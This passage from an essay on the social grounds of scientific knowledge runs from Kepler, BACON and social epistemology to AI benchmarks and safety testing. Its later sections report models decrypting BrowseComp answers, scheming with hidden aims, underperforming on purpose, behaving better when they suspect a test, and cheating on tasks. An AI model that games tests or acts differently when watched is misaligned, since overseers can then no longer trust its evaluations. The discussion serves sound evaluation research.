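Distance and time rise together, so the program tries *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*, which rises as *D*/*P* falls. It then multiplies *D*²/*P* by *D*/*P* and gets *D*³/*P*², which is almost exactly 1 for all three planets. Kepler announced the same relation in 1619.

In 1989 the philosopher Peter Slezak argued that programs like BACON refute the strong programme. He reasoned that if social causes were an essential part of how people arrive at scientific beliefs, nothing without a social life could derive a law from data. BACON does this without social interests or colleagues. Bloor and Harry Collins were among the contributors to the debate that followed.

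The main reply was that people had done the social part of the work before the program started. They chose to record distance and time and not, say, the planets' colours, and they decided how closely a number had to match before it counted as constant. They also supplied tidy data. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out that the first BACON program did not use real planets at all. It had three invented ones, with distances 1, 4 and 9 and times 1, 8 and 27, which Simon's group had made up to fit Kepler's law exactly. Those numbers also fit the formula

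*P* = (11/60)*D*² + (17/12)*D* − 6/10

which is useless for any other planet. At a distance of 16 it gives a time of 69, where Kepler's law gives 64. Heeffer suspects that the program missed this formula because its authors had set up its rules to find Kepler's. But the same rules also led it to Boyle's law for gases and Ohm's law for electric currents, so they were not made for Kepler alone.

Heeffer's other example is a stronger objection. Simon's group also had BACON find the law for how light bends when it enters water, which relates the sines of the two angles. They gave one version of the program the sines and another version lengths whose ratio is the sine. For centuries the standard figures had been those of the Greek astronomer Ptolemy, which show light entering water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees and bending to 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees. The increases are 7.5, 7 and 6.5 degrees,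 each half a degree smaller than the last, and the pattern continues to 80 degrees. Light doesn't actually bend in such a regular pattern. Ptolemy or a later copyist had smoothed the measurements with a rule that Babylonian astronomers used for their tables, so a program that accepted these figures as measurements would have found that rule instead of the law.

Kepler noticed the same pattern in a medieval table that copied Ptolemy's. He correctly concluded that its author had "laid his hand upon" the measurements, because the numbers were too regular. So he could detect a social cause in the data by reasoning carefully about the numbers, without knowing anything about the copyist's society.

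Another reply is that nothing is a discovery until a community accepts it. In *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* (1990), Downes argues that Gregor Mendel's work on heredity became an important discovery only when later biologists had a use for it. Downes also notes that Hans Krebs and his assistant Kurt Henseleit, who did much of the laboratory work, found how the liver makes urea, but Simon's program for that case imitates a single mind. The second point is a fair criticism of Simon, but the first depends on what "discovery" means, since Mendel's peas already followed his ratios in the 1860s, when hardly anyone was interested.

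Both sides claimed too much. BACON shows that getting from a clean table of data to a law requires no social cause, which some sociologists were reluctant to admit. It doesn't show that Kepler got there the same way. He had the figures for 17 years, looked for musical and geometrical harmonies that he believed God had built into the planets, rejected the law in March 1618 because of a calculation error, and accepted it that May. Heeffer compares BACON to a chess program, which can beat a grandmaster without showing how grandmasters think. Sociologists in the strong programme try to explain why people hold their beliefs, and a machine that reaches the same result by another route doesn't affect most of that explanation.

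### Do machines need a society?

BACON could only rediscover what people already knew. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) updates Collins's general explanation for why machines would struggle to do more. He thinks knowledge belongs to groups and that individuals acquire it by living among their members. Older AI programs failed because they ran on rules that programmers had extracted from experts, who could not state most of what they knew. Language models come closer because they absorb a great deal of what people write, but they lack what Collins calls primary socialisation, the early years in a family when a child learns to speak and to tell truth from lies. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his, but one didn't seem to exist and two were other authors' books with altered titles. He allows that later models might acquire something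 equivalent to a childhood.

Since then AI systems have produced knowledge that nobody had. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best previous method of that kind, known since 1969, needed 49. In October 2025 researchers at Google and Yale reported that a language model trained on data from single cells had predicted that a drug would make tumours more visible to the immune system when a little interferon was present, and that experiments on human cells supported the prediction. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture followed a year later. None of these systems went through primary socialisation, which happens in childhood, so it is not necessary for discovery.

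Collins can keep a good part of his view. Slezak's argument requires systems that start from nothing, but these learned from an enormous amount of human writing or data that scientists had collected. In the first and last cases, a computer could also check the answers by counting multiplications or verifying steps. Collins had already accepted that machines excel at games with completely specified rules, and a formal proof is close to such a game. In the cancer study, biologists chose the problem and did the experiments. Collins's thesis is safest where no quick test exists and scientists have to decide whom to take seriously.

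Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of judgement in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. Two physicists picked ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electric force. The papers came from viXra, a website for work outside the scientific mainstream, and choosing them took about ten hours for each subject. The team loaded each set into a separate customised version of ChatGPT 5.1 and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra.

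The physicists then asked ordinary ChatGPT and the customised versions eleven questions and marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, and the customised versions scored between 0 and 2. When asked whether gravitational waves exist, for example, a customised version said that they do but that they are not ripples in spacetime. The answers were fluent, and the team members who were not physicists could not have told which were wrong.

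This is a useful warning to anyone who consults a chatbot that a stranger has set up. It is weaker evidence that language models can't recognise bad science, because the program was instructed not to try. A physicist whose employer gave her the same instructions would write much the same answers. A better test would be to load the same papers without the instructions and see whether the marks fell. The marks for ordinary ChatGPT count a little against Collins, since it dismissed the fringe claims without any contact with physicists. Collins and colleagues explain this by the dominance of mainstream science on the internet. If so, the program, like a student with a good textbook, is reliable because of the work of the community that wrote its source.

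They also argue that scientists learn what to ignore through long personal contact with other specialists. Contact surely helps, but some fringe claims fail tests that need no contact at all. One customised version offered an exact formula for the inverse of the fine-structure constant:

2 × 3 × 11 × 41 ÷ 43 × ln 2 × π = 137.035999078

This matched the value that the international committee on physical constants recommended in 2018, 137.035999084, with a margin of error of 0.000000021. The match is less impressive than it looks, although the formula resembles what BACON does with products and ratios. Kepler's law uses one simple rule for every planet, whereas this formula had only one number to match and a huge choice of ingredients. Someone who takes the fifteen prime numbers below 50 together with π, *e*, ln 2 and the golden ratio, and multiplies by, divides by or leaves out each one, can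 write more than a billion different expressions. About one of them should fall within a hundred-millionth of any given number of that size by chance.

The committee's next recommended value, for 2022, was 137.035999177 with the same margin of error. The formula's result differs from this value by more than four times that margin. ChatGPT could have made the comparison if its instructions had allowed it to look at mainstream physics.

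## Can knowledge be social and still be reliable?

ChatGPT could answer questions about gravitational waves because physicists had written its sources, and a student with a textbook also relies on physicists. Philosophers long treated such reliance as second best to finding things out for oneself. The Royal Society's motto means roughly "take no one's word for it", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, but nearly everyone who learned of Boyle's experiments had to rely on his account of them.

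Social epistemology is the study of how groups, institutions and reliance on others produce or spoil knowledge. It grew quickly from the 1980s, partly in response to the sociologists. Its leading philosophers accept that science is a social activity and ask which ways of organising it lead to the truth more often. Sergio Sismondo argues in *Social Knowledge* (1993) that realists can accept much of what constructivists say about how scientists make discoveries, because realists need only claim that scientists sometimes find out about a material world that was already there.

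### Judging practices by their results

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman extended reliabilism from individuals to groups. Reliabilists ask how often eyesight or memory leads to true beliefs, and Goldman asked the same about refereeing, courtroom procedure and the press. He called the approach "veritistic", from the Latin for truth. *Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2000) covers speakers and listeners, editors and publishers, communication technologies, and laws.

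Goldman (2009), in *Social Epistemology*, scores a practice by how strongly it leads people to believe the true answer to a chosen question. Suppose that a drug is useless, and that doctors start out 50 per cent confident that it is. If journals publish only the trials in which it seemed to work, that confidence might fall to 20 per cent. If they publish every trial, it might rise to 90 per cent. Publishing every trial is therefore the better practice, whatever the editors' motives.

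The example is easy because we know from the start that the drug is useless. Real evaluators have to find out what is true, and sometimes they can. SCORE's researchers compared two ways of forecasting replications by checking the forecasts against the replication results, and DNA tests have shown which kinds of evidence led courts to convict innocent people. But nobody can yet judge rival ways of studying dark matter by their results, and for such questions Goldman's measure defines the goal but gives little help in reaching it.

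Goldman calls sociologists who avoid talk of truth "veriphobes". He points out that they take great care in archives and laboratories, which makes sense only if they want to get the story right. The argument works against anyone who rejects truth altogether, but Bloor doesn't reject it. His symmetry principle only rules out using a belief's truth to explain why people hold it.

*Truth and weak knowledge in Goldman's veritistic social epistemology* raises the problem that Goldman's definition of truth is compatible with constructivism. For Goldman, a true statement is one that describes reality successfully, and a constructivist could agree but say that scientists made that reality. Goldman therefore needs a separate argument that facts don't depend on communities. He asks whether a bacillus exists if 273 biochemists believe in it and 271 are sceptical. He then asks whether, if five more biochemists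 who were lost in the woods and presumed dead turn up and reject it, it follows that the bacillus never existed.

### Why a community needs stubborn members

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favours phlogiston over Lavoisier's chemistry by 51 to 49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures. If all chemists were perfectly rational, they would all change sides as soon as they heard, and nobody would keep working on a theory that was still almost as likely to be true. Anyone who wanted the community to reach the truth would prefer that a few chemists, like Priestley, stay with phlogiston. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory that they had moved, which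 turned out to be right.

Kitcher modelled the problem with "return functions", which give a method's chance of success when a given number of people work on it. Suppose three scientists can each use method A, which is more promising, or method B.

| Workers on A | Workers on B | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Chance at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
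| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.825 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The last column assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. With two scientists on A and one on B, both methods fail with probability 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.825. The group does best with that split, but a scientist who only wants to use the better method will choose A whatever the others do. If all three choose A, the group's chance of success is 0.80.

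Now suppose the scientists want credit, and each successful method earns a prize that its users share equally. The first scientist chooses A, where she can expect 0.60 of a prize, compared with 0.30 on B. The second also chooses A, where his expected share is 0.75 / 2 = 0.375. The third would get about 0.80 / 3 = 0.27 on A, so she chooses B for 0.30. Nobody then gains by switching, and self-interest has raised the group's chance of success from 0.80 to 0.825.

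The result depends on how the prize is awarded. If there is only one prize, and a coin toss decides who gets it when both methods succeed, the third scientist can expect only 0.19 on B. She stays on A, and the group's chance of success is back at 0.80. Kitcher's own model avoids this complication because he assumes that the two methods can't both succeed.

In a large community, if the first few workers give each method most of its chance of success, scientists seeking credit divide themselves roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects. If method A's prospects are 0.60 and method B's are 0.30, about 60 of 90 chemists will choose A and 30 will choose B, since each then has one chance in a hundred of the prize. Competition for credit can fail to divide the work this way when a method needs many people before it has much chance, because nobody gains by being the first to try it and everyone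 may stay on the popular one. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors can help because they can move a whole team at once.

Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science already has a good way of dividing effort, since it gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. But as Felipe Romero objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), this rule gives scientists little reason to check the discovery, and SCORE's results suggest that the problem matters. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected that real scientists don't know enough about their colleagues' work or the prospects of each method to calculate which one to pursue. Kitcher had already answered that a rough sense that too many people are using one method may be enough.

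Kevin Zollman objected in 2018 that credit may not be necessary. A scientist who wants the answer, and doesn't mind who finds it, would choose B in the example because that raises everyone's chance of learning it. Credit is still useful if such altruists are scarce. Kitcher had recognised this kind of altruism in 1990, but thought it differed from what philosophers usually mean by rationality.

Kitcher offered an alternative to the strong programme's view that rival research programmes persist because scientists have different social or ideological commitments. His model also supports Bloor's point that social causes need not distort science, because the desire for credit is a social cause that, in the right conditions, makes a community more likely to find the truth.

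### Longino's four conditions

Like the Edinburgh sociologists, the philosopher Helen Longino starts from the gap between evidence and theory. She thinks scientists can connect the two only with background assumptions. One of her examples in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) is the chipped stones that archaeologists find near early human remains. Researchers who thought men's hunting had driven human evolution saw them as hunting tools, while others, who gave the main role to women's gathering, saw them as tools for digging up and preparing plants.

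People rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares. Longino concludes that objectivity belongs to communities, and that only criticism can stop personal or political preferences from settling such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her four conditions for a community's criticism to be effective:

1. It has public venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
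2. It takes up criticism, so that its members' beliefs change over time in response.
3. It has public standards that critics can appeal to.
4. Its members have "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. Any point of view deserves a hearing at first, but people can lose their standing by refusing to engage with criticism.

These conditions can identify real faults. For example, reviewers violated the fourth when they recommended rejecting the same manuscript much more often under an unknown author's name than under a Nobel laureate's. But a community could meet all four conditions and still be wrong.

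Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives a test case. Four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, are 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent confident that a new treatment is better than the old one. The new treatment is in fact better. C and D think so and try it, but by bad luck both get results that count slightly against it. All four share their results and revise their beliefs by Bayes's theorem. Their confidence falls to 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent, so nobody thinks the new treatment is better. They all use the old one, and since this can't teach them anything about the new one, they never discover their mistake. With these numbers, C and D will both be unlucky 16 per cent of the time.

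These researchers share their results, respond to them, use the same standards and treat one another as equals. Longino could answer that her conditions make a community objective but not infallible. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she also requires that a belief fit its subject well enough for the community's purposes before it counts as knowledge. This reply is reasonable, but it means good criticism is only part of what makes a belief reliable.

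### Can scientists share too much?

If D had not heard about C's result, her confidence would have fallen only to about 56 per cent. She would have tried the treatment again and might have found that it was better. Zollman used computer simulations to see whether this happens more generally. His simulated researchers start with random levels of confidence in a new treatment. Those who favour it try it, and the others use the old one, whose success rate everyone knows. Each researcher then learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.

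He compared three networks. In the first, the researchers form a circle and each hears from two neighbours. The second is the same circle with one member connected to everyone. In the third, everyone hears from everyone else. Over 10,000 runs for each group size, the circle found the better treatment most often and the fully connected group least often, but the fully connected group was much faster when it succeeded. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck discourages only a few people, so others keep trying the treatment, but good results also spread more slowly.

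*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) showed that the benefit of limited communication depends on how hard the problem is. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each researcher tried a treatment 1,000 times per round. For groups of six, the circle's advantage fell to about two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and effectively vanished at 53 per cent. It also shrank in large groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the circle always found it but took 1,977 rounds.

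Sharing less is therefore poor advice in most cases. Limiting communication helps only when researchers have too little data to tell the options apart, and Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better to collect more data or have some people test the option they don't favour. Randomised trials in medicine already do the second by giving a new treatment to some patients whether or not their doctors prefer it. The more robust lesson from the simulations is that a community benefits if its members disagree for a while. The disagreement should not last too long, though, because, as Wu and O'Connor (2022) note in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, whatever keeps scientists working on different options can also delay their agreement on a successful theory.

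Scientists who all consult the same AI system could lose this useful disagreement. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated 100 research teams, each making 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a particular animal in a drug test. The value of each decision depended on several of the others. The AI system could advise on ten of the 20 decisions, and in one version it recommended the choices of the team doing best at the time.

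This uniform advice has much the same effect as the one researcher connected to everyone in Zollman's model. It reduced the variety of the teams' approaches by 25 per cent on average. The teams did better in the end only if they consulted the system in moderation and the ten decisions depended little on the other ten. Teams that could explore only five decisions by themselves kept a small benefit, but early gains often turned into losses for teams that could explore fifteen.

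Telling each team the single best decision to change, given its other choices, helped on a much wider range of problems than uniform advice did. The simulated adviser always knew which change would help most, but a version that sometimes made mistakes showed the same general pattern, with slightly worse results. The simulated teams could also tell at once whether a change had improved their research, which real teams often can't do for years. The simulations give a good reason to worry about uniform advice, but they don't show how much of it scientists are getting.

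### When agreement is a reason to trust

Most people can't check any of this research, so they need a way to tell when to believe scientists. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that they should look for consensus. In 2004 she reported on the abstracts of 928 climate change papers published between 1993 and 2003. Three quarters accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that human activity was warming the planet, and the rest took no position. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019) she adds that a consensus deserves trust when the community is diverse and open to criticism, an idea close to Longino's.

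A theorem about voting partly supports her. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 people is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

Independence matters greatly here. Suppose the 101 people announce their verdicts in turn, each considering the earlier verdicts along with her own evidence. If the first two agree, the third will side with them even if her evidence points the other way. Everyone after her is in the same position, because they cannot infer her evidence from her verdict. Economists call this an information cascade. If people rely on their own evidence when the earlier verdicts are evenly split, the group will settle on the right answer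 only about 69 per cent of the time, however large it is.

From outside, a consensus that formed because scientists followed one another can look like one based on good evidence. Climate scientists' agreement is strong evidence because it rests on thermometers, satellites, ice cores and the physics of gases, which are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way. An official announcement of agreement adds little further evidence. The philosopher Miriam Solomon found that consensus conferences called by the US National Institutes of Health usually took place after researchers had already agreed, and served mainly to inform doctors, insurers and the public.

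Oreskes also discusses cases in which scientists went wrong. In 1873 the American doctor Edward Clarke argued, from seven patients, that higher education damaged women's reproductive health. The physician Mary Putnam Jacobi surveyed women and found little support for his theory, but it remained influential. Oreskes blames the prejudices of a mostly male profession. On continental drift, she points out that the strongest opposition came from American geologists and that others were more open to the theory. These are good explanations, but they also show a difficulty with her test. After a theory has failed, it is easy to find that the consensus was too narrow or never complete, but people at the time have to judge without knowing the outcome.

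Harry Collins and Robert Evans addressed trust as sociologists of science. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they complained that their colleagues had shown why outsiders should have a say in technical decisions but not where that say should end. They argued that a say in technical questions should depend on expertise, whether or not the person has a degree.

Collins and Evans's main example was a study by the sociologist Brian Wynne of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on their hills, and the government stopped them selling sheep. Officials expected the contamination to fall within weeks because they relied on research on clay soils, which hold on to caesium. But the hills were acid peat, where plants kept taking up the caesium. The farmers also warned that sheep used to open hills would do badly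 in the fenced plots of an experiment that scientists later abandoned. Collins and Evans argued that officials should have listened to these farmers because they were experts on hill sheep, not because every citizen's opinion counts equally.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans called the ability to do scientific work "contributory expertise", and the ability to talk about it as fluently as the people who do it "interactional expertise". Collins later tested his own interactional expertise by answering questions about gravitational waves alongside a physicist. Nine specialists read the answers and tried to tell which of the two was the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins. The result shows how much a sociologist can learn by spending decades among physicists. It also shows that laypeople may mistake a fluent speaker for someone who has done experiments.

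Laypeople can sometimes judge experts by their results. In a 2001 essay, Goldman pointed out that someone who can't calculate an eclipse can still see whether it came when the astronomer said it would. He also listed other clues, such as an expert's credentials and interests, and whether other experts independently agree. Track records are the best clue, but they are hard to find for experts whose predictions take decades to test.

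Wynne objected in 2003 that Collins and Evans had taken for granted which question needed answering. Officials treated the Chernobyl fallout as a problem of measuring caesium, but the farmers also wanted to know whether they could trust the institutions doing the measuring. Wynne was right that expertise in a subject doesn't entitle anyone to decide which questions matter. But once people have agreed to ask how long caesium stays in peat, some of them can answer better than others.

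### What these projects assume

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sociologists in the strong programme thought philosophers' efforts to state norms for science were misdirected because working scientists rely on quite different considerations. This complaint is stronger against older philosophy than against Kitcher or Longino, whose accounts start from the ambitions and unexamined assumptions of scientists.

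A more serious complaint follows from Barry Barnes and Bloor's view that every standard of evidence belongs to some community. Anyone who scores a practice by how much true belief it produces has to decide what is true, and can do so only by standards that she and her colleagues accept. Zollman had programmed the new treatment to be better, so he could tell that the circle did better. Scientists never get that information about their own theories. On this view, a project like Goldman's looks like one community applying its own standards to another's work.

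The complaint isn't decisive, because evaluators don't have to stand outside every community. They need only a check that doesn't depend on the practice they are judging. Editors had approved every paper that SCORE's researchers retested, but the new volunteers' behavior didn't depend on what the editors thought. The complaint has much more force where nobody has such a check, as with dark matter.

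Meaning finitism suggests another hidden assumption, that a norm such as "respond to criticism" settles how it should be applied. When Joseph Weber published his long answer to his critics in 1976, nobody replied. By Longino's conditions, either the physicists had failed to take up criticism or Weber had already lost his equal standing by not answering theirs properly. The conditions don't settle which, so the physicists had to judge for themselves. A proponent of the strong programme would ask what caused their judgment. An evaluator would also ask whether they judged well, and it's relevant that LIGO's far more sensitive detectors have never recorded the pulses Weber reported.

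## What grounds the evidence of AI researchers?

Physicists eventually built detectors good enough to show that Weber's critics were right. AI researchers can settle some of their claims within minutes but may never settle others. If a company says its model can write a program to sort a million addresses, anyone can run the program and check the list. But before anyone can check a claim that the model has no hidden harmful aims, somebody has to decide what would count as a test.

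Many claims fall between these two. Researchers usually support them with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare AI systems.

### From a score to an ability

ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in computer vision, was a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015, and researchers concluded that computers were getting better at recognising pictures in general. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) ask what must be true for that conclusion to follow. They borrow their method from psychologists, who have long had to justify treating intelligence test scores as measures of intelligence. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

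The conclusion about ImageNet takes three steps, and each needs its own assumptions.

| Step | Assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to new pictures of the same kind | Nobody fitted the programs to the test pictures, which are a large and fair sample | On a fresh set, collected in the same way, programs did 11 to 14 per cent worse but kept their order |
| From there to other picture tests | Results hold up on related tasks and under other scoring rules | Scores often drop sharply, but the order mostly survives |
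| From there to recognising pictures in general | The classes, pictures and scoring rule capture what the ability is | About a fifth of the pictures have more than one plausible label |

The oddest part is ImageNet's scoring rule, which gave each picture one correct label and allowed a program five guesses. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a program got full marks if it guessed that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. It got none if it guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the picture showed a dog in a street. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is good evidence about which of two programs is better but poor evidence about how good either one is.

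Language model benchmarks often don't define the ability they are meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 such benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition. Slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. A benchmark for "reasoning" that doesn't define reasoning can still rank models, but it is hard to say what the ranking means.

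A model can also get a test's answers in a way that the test's makers did not foresee. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answers. This takes considerable skill, but not the search skill that BrowseComp scores are supposed to represent.

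### How a few tests steer a field

Benchmarks have authority in AI research partly because DARPA, the American defence agency that paid for much of the research, needed to know whether the work was making progress. Researchers had repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised. In 1966, for example, the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted a standard arrangement of a concrete task, public data for building systems, and separate data for scoring them. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that beating the best existing score has since become the "iron rule" by which researchers justify a new method.

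Branford and Kraft argue that a few prominent benchmarks now determine which systems people build. The winners get citations, downloads and public trust, and only rich companies can afford to compete for them. This is plausible, but their argument is philosophical, and they don't measure what researchers would have done otherwise.

A test can be partly arbitrary and still pick out methods that work elsewhere. ImageNet's organisers added 90 breeds of dog to make the contest harder, so for several years part of what counted as progress in computer vision was telling dog breeds apart. This is a clear case of a community's convention shaping research. Yet when other researchers took six methods that had done well on ImageNet and trained them on a different collection of pictures, the gains were similar, so the choice of dogs did not determine which methods worked.

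Interests can distort scores more directly. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. They also report that OpenAI advertised its o3 model in 2024 with the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the problems, but neither it nor Epoch AI, which produced them, disclosed this until the model's release. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, and outsiders could not tell whether the company kept it. AI proofs of open conjectures avoid that doubt, because there was no known answer to train on.

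### When the world does the marking

Software that runs offers a similar check, but research on self-improving AI shows its limit. Researchers in this area build systems that revise their own instructions, tools or training, and hope that the systems will also get better at revising. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate the signal a system uses to choose its changes from an audit that plays no part in the choice. In one experiment they describe, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the model's accuracy on a hidden answer key stayed flat. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

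A review of 90 studies of self-improving systems found that 60 per cent tested the result on tasks that were not used to choose the changes. Only 22 per cent ran the whole process at least twice and audited each run. Of the 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better method of improvement, just four compared the old and new methods from the same starting point with the same budget.

A program's tests therefore check only the cases they cover, but ordinary use also checks the program in ways that no researcher chose. Suppose a payroll program passes every test but underpays anyone who started work on 29 February. Sooner or later one of those employees will complain, even without knowing about the benchmark that the program's author topped.

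A reader commenting on the online essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* contrasts research on what AI can do with research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The reader argues that the first kind is eventually tested against hard measures such as revenue, and that researchers can try again after a failure. Alignment research, in the reader's view, depends on human judgement, which may be faulty, and may not allow a second try. Revenue is a crude measure, since people also pay for things that don't work, but researchers can't determine it by agreeing among themselves.

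### The regress in safety tests

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than the last one, it means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built. These scores are useful for many harms. For example, if a test asks for the dose of a drug, a pharmacist can say whether the answer was dangerous.

The difficult cases concern scheming, researchers' term for a system covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Harry Collins described his experimenters' regress with gravitational-wave detectors in mind, but tests for scheming can involve the same circularity. A good test catches the models that have hidden aims and clears those that don't. To check this, researchers need known examples of both kinds, but they built the test to find out which models have hidden aims. A model that passes may have no hidden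 aims, or the test may have failed to detect them.

Physicists answered Collins with calibration, and AI safety researchers have their own version of it. They train a model to have a known flaw and see whether a test finds it. Such a model is called a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. The one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds small notes about data types to its program code when it judges that it is being tested, so researchers can detect this judgment even when the model never mentions it. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on a game in which auditors tried ten ways of detecting models that underperform on purpose.

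Weber's critics sent electrical pulses into their bars, and Collins asked whether a pulse was enough like a gravitational wave. The same doubt applies to planted flaws, because an aim that developers trained into a model in a week may leave different traces from one that grew unnoticed over months of training. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a test flags 95 per cent of models with planted aims and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If real aims leave the same traces as planted ones, a model that passes has a 0.6 per cent chance of having a hidden aim. If there is instead one chance in four that the test flags real aims no more often than it flags harmless models, the figure rises to 3.1 per cent. Passing more tests with the same weakness can never lower it below 2.7 per cent.

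Researchers can also calibrate on flaws that nobody planted. UK AISI checked its automatic cheating monitor against examples that people had found by hand, and so estimated how many cases the monitor misses. The institute rightly treats its counts as lower bounds, because cheating subtle enough to escape both the monitor and the people would not appear in the comparison.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about training. If the evaluator who checks a system's reports makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that scores as well as possible will report what the evaluator would conclude rather than what is true. For example, suppose a developer rewards a system for its reports on whether programs are correct, and the evaluator always overlooks one type of error. A system that learns this will score higher by calling programs with that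 error correct than by telling the truth. Real training doesn't produce perfect systems, so the theorem describes a pressure more than a certainty. The pressure disappears if the evaluator can observe the truth, for instance by running a program whose correct output is known. It is strongest where the evaluator can rely only on opinion.

Evidence from real use is one way to ground safety tests. OpenAI paused a new model's use inside the company after a series of incidents and wrote tests based on them. It reports that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in later use, which provided a check on the tests themselves. Another OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, describes replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how an unreleased model would respond.

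Few outsiders can repeat studies of real conversations with a model, because the conversations are private and, as OpenAI concedes, the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model. Observing real use also can't reveal the most alarming cases before they happen. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a model on the internet to find out whether it can spread copies of itself that nobody can shut down.

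### Systems that suspect a test

A language model may respond differently when something in its instructions looks like a test, whereas a gravitational wave does not change when it passes a detector. In the position paper *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators have to plan for systems that reason strategically about their situation.

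Models have become much better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI figures for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and version 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. But version 4.6 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for version 4.5. Anyone who read only what the models wrote unprompted would have concluded that they were becoming less suspicious of being tested.

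Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs that they are treating a situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the company found such signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic does not say whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, readers cannot adjust the other safety results for the effect of that suspicion.

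A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable models a task that invited cheating. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a behavioural benchmark, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative.

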